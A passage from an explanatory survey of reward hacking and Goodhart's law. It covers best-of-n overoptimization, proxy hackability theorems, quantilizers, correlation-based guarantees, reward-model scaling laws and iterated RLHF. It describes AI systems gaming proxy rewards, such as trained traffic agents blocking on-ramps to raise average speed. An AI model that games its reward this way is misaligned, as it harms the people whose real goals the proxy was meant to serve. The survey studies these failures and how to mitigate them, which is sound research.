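The result depends on comparing the two proxies at the same threshold. In this example, the chance that an option passes the threshold is also about (1/m)^(b−1), so someone who keeps the top 1 per cent gets an expected goal of about 0.01 whatever b is. The lighter tail is worse for someone who requires a score of 10, but not for someone who selects a fixed share of options or draws a fixed number of samples.

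### One over-scored candidate in 1,000

Stronger selection can lower the goal even when the error has no heavy tail and is independent of the goal. Suppose the goal is standard normal and the proxy equals the goal, except that each candidate, whatever its true value, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 10 points too high. Someone draws n candidates and keeps the top scorer. If none is over-scored, the best candidate wins. If any are, the best of the over-scored ones almost certainly wins, because 10 points is far more than the usual difference between candidates.

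At n = 100, there is a 90 per cent chance that no candidate is over-scored, in which case the winner's goal value averages 2.51. Otherwise, there is usually exactly one over-scored candidate, and it wins with an average goal value of 0. The overall average is 2.27. As n increases, this average peaks at about 2.29 near n = 135.

At n = 3,000, there are three over-scored candidates on average, so the winner is typically the best of only about three, and the expected goal is 0.89. The low point is 0.88, at around n = 2,600. The expected goal rises to 1.50 at n = 10,000, with about ten over-scored candidates, and to 2.5 at n = 100,000, with about 100. This last value is above the earlier peak.

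The failure is extremal, because a small test sample would probably contain only exact scores. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, however, the outcome is "none", because the goal grows without limit and the correlation among the very top scorers tends to 1. Kwa and colleagues write that independence and light tails together prevent overoptimization, which is true in the limit, but here the goal falls by more than half before recovering.

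Under a stricter condition, stronger selection never makes the true result worse. Gui and colleagues prove this for a bounded goal and an independent error that is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal errors meet this condition, but an error that is either 0 or 10 does not, because of the gap between the two values.

### The shapes of the best-of-n curve

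Small changes to the example produce very different curves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four shapes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline ("reward hacking"), decline followed by improvement ("reward grokking") and immediate decline. The first four rows below reproduce them in that order. In each row, the over-scored candidates get 10 extra points, and the others have exact scores and standard normal goal values. The entries show the winner's expected goal value.

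| Over-scored candidates | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 3,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 1,000, goal always −3 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 1 in 5, goal normal with mean −3, s.d. 1 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 5, goal always −3 | −0.6 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000, goal as for the rest | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

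As selection gets stronger, the true result may fall at once, depending on how common the over-scored candidates are. It can recover if those candidates differ from one another, because selecting by the proxy can then still find the best of them.

The last row is the original example, and it conflicts with a theorem in the same paper. Khalaf and colleagues claim that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative goal, but this curve has two. Although the goal in the example is unbounded and sometimes negative, limiting it to between −6 and 6 and then adding 6 to every value makes it meet both conditions without changing the curve's shape.

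Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that fits the example. They show that the best-of-n curve cannot have more turning points than the calibration curve, which gives the expected goal at each rank of the proxy score. In the original example, the expected goal rises with the score to about 5.1, falls to about −3.75 once most candidates are over-scored, and then rises again. The calibration curve therefore has two turning points, so the best-of-n curve may also have two.

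Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that chooses n by using a sample of true scores to find where the best-of-n curve is flat. If the curve has a single peak, this is the best n. In the example, the algorithm could instead return the trough near 2,600.

### Experiments with real reward models

Khalaf and colleagues first built a proxy with a known flaw. Across 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy agree with the goal except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed only the top 5 per cent, best-of-n overoptimized. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours high scores, did about 10 per cent better on the goal than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards, once they had tuned it.

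They then followed Gao and colleagues in using small reward models as proxies for a larger one, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the larger model's score rose and then fell as selection got stronger. In others, it fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that choose robot actions from images and instructions. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Soft selection helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

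*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule for each prompt according to how its responses' scores are distributed. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the paper uses "heavy tail" in an unusual sense, to mean that many responses score near the top. In that case the method selects cautiously, with weights that grow roughly in proportion to the score. When high scores are rare, it favours them much more strongly.

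Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-n typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. A method that was always cautious avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided the decline and generally reached higher accuracy than the cautious one. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of the tail is noisy below 50 samples and can be wrong when the score distribution has several peaks, as it does in the over-scored example.

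Gui and colleagues cast doubt on whether the shape of the scores is the right thing to measure. They used public data in which 13 reward models had scored 32 responses per prompt on five tasks with checkable answers. For each of the 65 pairs of model and task, they compared the accuracy of the highest-scoring eighth of responses with the average accuracy. The top eighth was less accurate than average in only six pairs, all in a Python programming task.

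In three of the six cases, accuracy fell as soon as selection began. With Starling-7B, it was 16.5 percentage points lower at 32 samples than at one, even though Kwa and colleagues had found scores from a Starling 7B model to be roughly normal. In a fourth case, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and then fell by 5.9 percentage points.

Gui and colleagues used held-out data to test which measurements could predict where a limit on n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the accuracy of the top-scoring responses reached 0.98 and ordinary rank accuracy reached 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which anyone can compute without knowing the right answers, reached 0.36. They lacked the data to run the Best-of-Tails method, so they did not test it directly, but the results suggest that users need some correct answers to tell whether high scores are trustworthy.

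In the six failing cases, limiting n where the top responses looked bad raised accuracy by 9.2 points, and soft selection did about as well. The average gain across all 65 cases was below one point because most had no failure to fix.

These results cover at most 32 samples. Best-of-n rarely selects from the top fraction δ of scores until n approaches 1/δ, so a flaw in the top thousandth rarely affects the result until n is in the hundreds. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, where the error had a fairly mild heavy tail (a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), the goal was still rising at 512 samples, although their theorem guarantees that it eventually falls back to its average.

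## Can a proxy be safe for an optimizer of any strength?

Whether selecting on a proxy keeps improving the goal depends on the tails of the proxy's error distribution and on how the error relates to the goal. Designers rarely know either for the extreme cases that matter, so they might want a proxy that stays safe however hard a system optimizes it and whatever method it uses. Most mathematical results on this are negative, and the positive ones rely on limiting the system rather than improving the proxy.

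### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes. A person's utility, the goal G here, rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot searches.

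Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true goal G is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement, so the proxy M is the sum of those two. If the measured attributes start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, M is 2 and G is 16. Moving all four to 5 raises M to 10 and G to 20, its maximum. Maximizing M takes the measured attributes to 7.1 each and the others to zero, which lowers G to 14.1, below its starting value. The error M − G is minus the sum of the omitted attributes, so it rises as the system takes resources away from them.

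The loss in this example is modest, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the attainable states with at least that much utility form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. For any level of utility, however low, optimization eventually takes G below that level if the attribute's minimum is low enough.

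The proof shows why the robot's search method doesn't matter. Among the attainable states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, so a state with a higher proxy value exists. By definition, any state with a higher proxy value than the first has utility below u, however the robot finds it.

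A smaller example shows how much depends on the minimum. Let two attributes x and y share a fixed budget, x + y ≤ 0, and let

G = −e^(−x) − e^(−y).

Each additional unit of an attribute adds less to G than the last, and as an attribute runs short, each further unit lost lowers G by more. The proxy is x alone, and the world starts at x = −2 and y = 2, where G is −7.5. As the robot moves resources from y to x, G rises to −2 when both are zero, then falls. If y cannot go below −1, the robot stops with G at −3.1, which is still better than the start. If y can go down to −5, G ends at −148.

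Diminishing returns matter too. If G were 2x + y, the robot could keep moving resources from y to x and G would rise indefinitely, even though the proxy still omits y. If G were x + 2y, G would fall without limit from the start. An omission therefore causes unlimited harm only when the omitted attribute competes with the measured ones, can fall almost without limit and ends up worth more than what replaces it. In the first version of the example, diminishing returns eventually make y worth more than x, because y becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer and x becomes less valuable as it gets more plentiful.

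Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute fixed. A suitable proxy would then rise only when G did, but the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes where resources currently do the most good. This reliably helps only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

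### Proxies that never reverse a preference

Perhaps designers could leave things out more carefully. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what a perfectly safe proxy would be. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy may choose them at random with fixed probabilities. A proxy is unhackable if there are no two available policies π and π′ such that

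M(π) < M(π′) and G(π) > G(π′),

where M and G are now expected values. The proxy may treat two policies as equal when the goal does not, but it may never reverse a preference.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Whenever this proxy scores one outcome above another, the gap is at least 1, so the kitchen, which it ignores, can cancel the gap but not reverse it.

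This proxy becomes hackable when policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. They score 0.9 and 0 on the proxy, but 0.9 and 1 on the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If all stochastic policies are available and the goal doesn't rate every policy the same, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or rates them all the same. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear scores rank policies differently and neither is constant, then wherever a policy can change slightly in every direction, some small change raises one score and lowers the other.

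Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 99 per cent of the time, scores 1.99 on the proxy and 2.99 on the goal. If it always cleans the attic but never cleans the kitchen, the proxy rises to 2 and the goal falls to 2.

The exceptions are restricted sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the goal. They construct it by gradually altering the goal until two policies it ranked differently tie, just before any preference reverses. The result covers a robot that never randomizes in a finite environment, because such a robot has finitely many policies. But the construction starts from the goal, which the designer was unable to write down.

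Neural networks fall between these cases. A network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only a small fraction of all possible policies for long texts, so the impossibility theorem does not strictly apply. But the same reasoning applies to the parameters. Wherever the direction that most improves the proxy differs from the direction that most improves the goal, some small change to the parameters improves the proxy and harms the goal.

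Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if some policy that washes no dishes would solve climate change, even though training on dishes would never find that policy. The definition also ignores whether an optimizer gains anything from the harmful change. The cleaning robot gains nothing by abandoning the kitchen unless time or energy is short, which is the kind of shared limit that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume.

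The definition also doesn't measure how much harm a flaw does, and a small flaw can do a lot. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent gets a large reward for reaching a final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives one-twentieth of the goal's reward for being in a state that is only a step towards the goal. An agent that maximizes the proxy never leaves that state, because collecting the smaller reward continuously yields a higher average than reaching the goal and waiting to try again.

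### How much information a safe proxy needs

If nearly every simplified proxy is hackable, designers might try to make the proxy more detailed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much detail would be enough. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and not the actions that led to them. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy value.

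They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen with no knowledge of the goal or the environment achieves little but also does little damage, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. A highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues set a threshold V between the expected goal values of these two cases, and call anything below it catastrophic. Their main theorem says that a proxy which keeps the agent above V must carry at least

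D / p

bits of information about the goal. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, because it may turn out to be unattainable. The proxy must in effect contain a list of roughly 1/p alternatives.

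Suppose that one outcome in a million is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and V is 0.5. In the simplest version of the model, D is then about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about nine billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte, which modern training datasets can easily supply.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a power grid's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. For D to reach a terabyte at V = 0.5, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2^(10¹³). They could be that rare if most conceivable sequences of logs and prompts are noise, but a short rule might exclude nearly all the noise.

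The theorem excludes such rules by assuming that the goal values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value but keeps the groups independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list could still be enormous, and they leave richer forms of generalization to later work. For example, a person who objects to disabling safety sensors probably objects to it in a great many groups.

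Another assumption is that the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the goal provides. Developers violate this assumption when they collect judgements on outputs their models have produced, because those outputs show which outcomes are attainable. They can then concentrate their effort on outcomes that might occur.

Marklund and colleagues say in their abstract that the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but they are more cautious in their conclusion. They acknowledge that when developers stop reinforcement learning early and then freeze the model's parameters, as often happens, the deployed system does not explicitly optimize an objective. Whether it might behave as if it did is an open question. The theorem gives reason to worry about an idealized agent that maximizes a fixed objective perfectly, but it does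 not estimate the danger from a particular trained model.

A further result concerns weaker agents, which are penalized for KL divergence from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies. Some proxy and some level of optimization pressure then give a better expected result than any uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply, as long as the policies in the mixture are not always equally good. A slight shift towards higher proxy values helps whenever proxy and goal are positively correlated across those policies. When the same proxy carries too little information for full optimization to be safe, moderate capability gives better results than either none or full capability. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The result guarantees only that some gain is possible, perhaps a tiny one, and doesn't specify how much pressure to apply.

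### Choosing at random from the top

A quantilizer is one way to set that limit. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, defines a q-quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by their proxy value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions people usually take in the same situation.

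The guarantee follows from a short calculation. A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q.

In the earlier best-of-n example, one candidate in 1,000 scores 10 points too high and always has a goal value of −3. The expected error under the base distribution is therefore 0.01 points.

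| Fraction q | Over-scored share of choices | Expected error | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 | −3.0 |

The error equals the bound in every row because all the over-scored candidates are at the very top of the ranking. The same kind of bound holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, since an output can be selected only if it is among the n draws. Drawing 100 outputs therefore multiplies the expected cost by at most 100, the same limit as for choosing from the top 1 per cent.

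The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, but the base distribution must rarely produce them. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the base distribution comes from human behaviour. A teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. To choose q, the designer also needs a rough estimate of the expected cost. In the example, the scores alone would not show that 1 per cent was a good choice and 0.1 per cent a terrible one.

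The same limit applies to good actions. If people find a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent finds it at most once in 10,000.

Long sequences of decisions weaken the guarantee. If a system chooses from the top 10 per cent separately at each of five steps, some sequences become up to 100,000 times as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of step-by-step decisions, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

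### A guarantee from correlation

A quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a guarantee that improves as the proxy does. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the goal is r > 0 across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy and the goal may disagree completely elsewhere. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy.

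*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this criterion as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. A proxy can reverse many preferences and still meet it, as long as the policy that maximizes the proxy does at least as well on the true goal as the base policy.

Let ΔG and ΔM be the changes in expected goal and proxy relative to the base policy, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

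ΔG ≥ (1/r) · (ΔM − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new behaviour differs from the old. It is the ratio of new to old probability for each situation-action pair, averaged over the new behaviour, minus 1.

For selection from the top fraction q, χ² is 1/q − 1. With a correlation of r = 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores, choosing from the top 10 per cent guarantees a gain of at least 0.50 standard deviations on the goal. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at about the top 4 per cent, and for the top 1 per cent the formula allows a loss of up to 1.9 standard deviations. If goal and proxy were jointly normal, the gains for the top 10 and top 1 per cent would be 1.6 and 2.4. The guarantee is much weaker because it covers every pattern of error compatible with a correlation of 0.9.

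Laidlaw and colleagues turn the formula into a training method that subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. Developers more often penalize KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a model gained a large reward with almost no KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence of the same change is about ten billion, so the penalty easily outweighs the gain.

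The method penalizes changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in the actions it chooses. One experiment simulates insulin treatment for diabetes, with a proxy that puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it eventually takes glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median goal score over five runs, where higher is better.

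| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |

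With no penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The χ² penalty beat the base policy in all four tasks. Its advantage over the KL penalty was large for glucose, but for the language model it was smaller than the variation between runs. The scores also somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve in practice, because they come from whichever penalty strength did best on the goal, and a developer who cannot measure the goal could not have picked that strength.

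Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst case directly. They consider every goal that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, find the one on which the current policy would do worst, and improve the policy against it. In the same notation, their bound is

ΔG ≥ r·ΔM − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔM²).

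For the top 10 per cent in the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.50 to 0.52. Both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition, ΔM > √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the newer bound guarantees improvement for the same policies as the older one, but it gives training a more accurate target. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments, and more consistent performance across a range of correlations.

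Both methods need a value for r. To measure it, someone has to judge how well a sample of the base policy's behaviour meets the true goal. Liu and colleagues treat r as a setting, so a developer who is unsure of it can choose a lower value and get a more cautious policy. Neither guarantee covers actions that the base policy never takes. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't constrain the true goal for those actions, so the true result could be arbitrarily bad. A language model that samples its words gives almost every text some probability, so few texts are excluded outright. But making a very rare text more likely raises χ² so much that the guarantee stops being useful long before the model could produce that text often.

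## Does the method of search change the outcome?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof covers every search method, but only once the proxy is close to its highest attainable value. Optimization usually stops well before that, and two methods can reach the same proxy score with very different outputs. Researchers test whether the method matters by holding the proxy fixed and varying the search.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same proxy

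Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment, with a large reward model in place of people and smaller ones as proxies. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 series language model's answers to written instructions against each proxy. Some runs used best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and others used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the goal G to average zero for that model. The fitted laws are

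best-of-n: G = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: G = d(a − b·log d)

with separate values of a and b for each method. The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the goal peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b·log d. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the goal there is b times that distance.

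The table uses invented coefficients to show how the curves differ. They are a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples for best-of-n | Goal, best-of-n | Goal, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 2 × 10²⁴ | −3.6 | 1.48 |

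Best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples here and has lost very little by 60,000. It would lose its whole gain at four times the peak's KL divergence, but reaching that point would take 200 billion samples per question, more than anyone can draw. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. It peaks at a KL divergence near 55 nats and loses its whole gain near 400.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b under both methods. For the reinforcement learning law, b is in the exponent of the formula for the peak's height, so a small error in estimating b causes a large error in the forecast. In the example, cutting b from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the height of the peak.

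The laws describe averages over many questions, and the results for a single question can be much less regular. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a goal score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the goal. At 30,000 samples, it was a description of a pothole, and the goal score rose to 0.55.

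When Gao and colleagues plotted the goal score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same goal score, but its goal score later peaked higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

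### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning at first improved performance on the goal less than best-of-n did, and later harmed it less. This does not make reinforcement learning safer, because divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods. Best-of-n draws every output from the starting model, so its divergence grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, as evolutionary search builds on earlier generations, and without a penalty on divergence, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

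Much of that movement may have nothing to do with the score. Suppose a model used to make ten choices at random with even odds, such as which of two greetings to use, and training fixes all ten without affecting the proxy or the goal. Each fixed choice adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a total of 6.9 nats, as much as best-of-2,800 sampling.

Best-of-n wastes very little by comparison. Suppose the goal is normally distributed across the starting model's outputs, with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality by which, for any positive t,

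gain in G ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

gain in G ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

This ceiling applies to any method of search. At the divergence of best-of-1,000, it is 3.44 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000 achieves 3.24 when it selects by the goal itself. So even with a perfect proxy, reinforcement learning could beat best-of-n by at most about 6 per cent at that divergence.

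*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains that the KL formula for best-of-n is in general only an upper bound. If the top-scoring answer already comes up half the time, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of log 2 from the original model, however large n is. Aminian and colleagues also found that soft selection among the n outputs reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy was poor.

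Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the proxy score was higher with the penalty, but the goal score was not measurably better. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Are the coefficients regressional and extremal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues suggest a link between the fitted laws and Garrabrant's variants. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d under both methods. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the goal would also rise in proportion to d, but more slowly, so they treat the gap between the proxy's slope and a as the regressional loss. They attribute b, which bends the goal's curve downwards, mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and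 keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

This is an interpretation, since no run isolated either mechanism, and the mathematics raises some problems for it. In the reinforcement learning law, a is the goal score at d = 1, where log d is zero. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would change the ratio of a to b, which is awkward if each coefficient represents a separate mechanism. The law also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues accept that it probably fails close to the starting model. For best-of-n, they found that a straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly, which makes "the proxy's slope" hard to determine.

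The extremal reading of b is plausible but not the only one, because two coefficients can't distinguish between the four mechanisms. In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the starting model, so the winners can differ from the reward model's training examples only in being rare. The goal can also fall because the error's spread depends on the goal, as in the earlier examples. Gao and colleagues add that a causal failure would look like a regressional one in their data, and they considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies.

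### How much data a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models did barely better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data improved the goal score, but they found no simple law for how a and b changed with the amount of data.

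Aouad and colleagues propose one. Their goal is the score of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these. With C as the number of comparisons, the gain in the goal is roughly proportional to

√min(log C, KL).

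The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. It held with noisy labels and under two kinds of optimization, best-of-n and tilting. Tilting multiplies the probability of each output by an exponential function of its score, which gives the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The agreement suggests that best-of-n and this ideal solution are similar, but it doesn't show whether a long training run behaves the same way.

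Under this law, improvement grows very slowly with data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log C from 8.0 to 12.6, and the greatest possible gain by about 25 per cent. The law also suggests a KL budget close to log C. A much smaller budget forgoes possible improvement, while a larger one adds none and risks overoptimization. In the theory, the useful budget is smaller if only a fraction of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt.

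The theory assumes that the goal values of different answers are independent, as Marklund and colleagues assumed for outcomes, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, so the close fit is somewhat surprising. The formula also levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues fall. It gives the point at which the proxy provides no further information, but not how much harm a model does by optimizing past it.

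### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new judgements on the optimized model's outputs, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law would imply for this. Suppose each of k rounds covers a distance d/k and a and b never change. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the goal, and the total is

G = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

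With k rounds, the extra term moves the peak to k times the distance and makes it k times as high, so four rounds would give four times the best single-round gain. Gao and colleagues caution that this can hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a language model with 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion served as the goal. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO).

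After one round, the goal score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence in runs that restarted from the original model. Training the proxy on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Some of that benefit came from having more data, but runs that kept the total amount of data fixed and sampled it from every round also avoided the collapse. Judgements of the outputs that optimization produces therefore seem to be more useful than the same number of judgements of the original model's outputs.

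Gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in every design. The formula would not predict this with constant coefficients, although restarting each round also breaks its assumption that distances add up. The runs that continued from the previous round's model come closest to meeting that assumption, but they did worst. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average goal score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The formula assumes short rounds that stop before serious damage, whereas these runs went past the peak and could not recover. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final models worked better, but the most badly overoptimized runs still did not recover.

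### Why the path turns

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the frequencies that policies can achieve form a region with flat sides and corners. The expected proxy and the expected goal are both linear functions of these frequencies, so each has one fixed direction in which it rises fastest.

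Suppose two numbers describe a courier robot's behaviour, x for deliveries and y for speeding, both measured relative to its initial behaviour. The proxy is 2x + y and the goal is 2x − y. The robot can raise x to at most 1 and y to at most 2. Steepest ascent moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it first adds two units of x for each unit of y. At x = 1 and y = 0.5, the proxy is 2.5 and the goal is 1.5. Deliveries have now reached their limit, so only speeding can raise the proxy further. The search ends at x = 1 and y = 2, where the proxy is 4 and the goal is 0.

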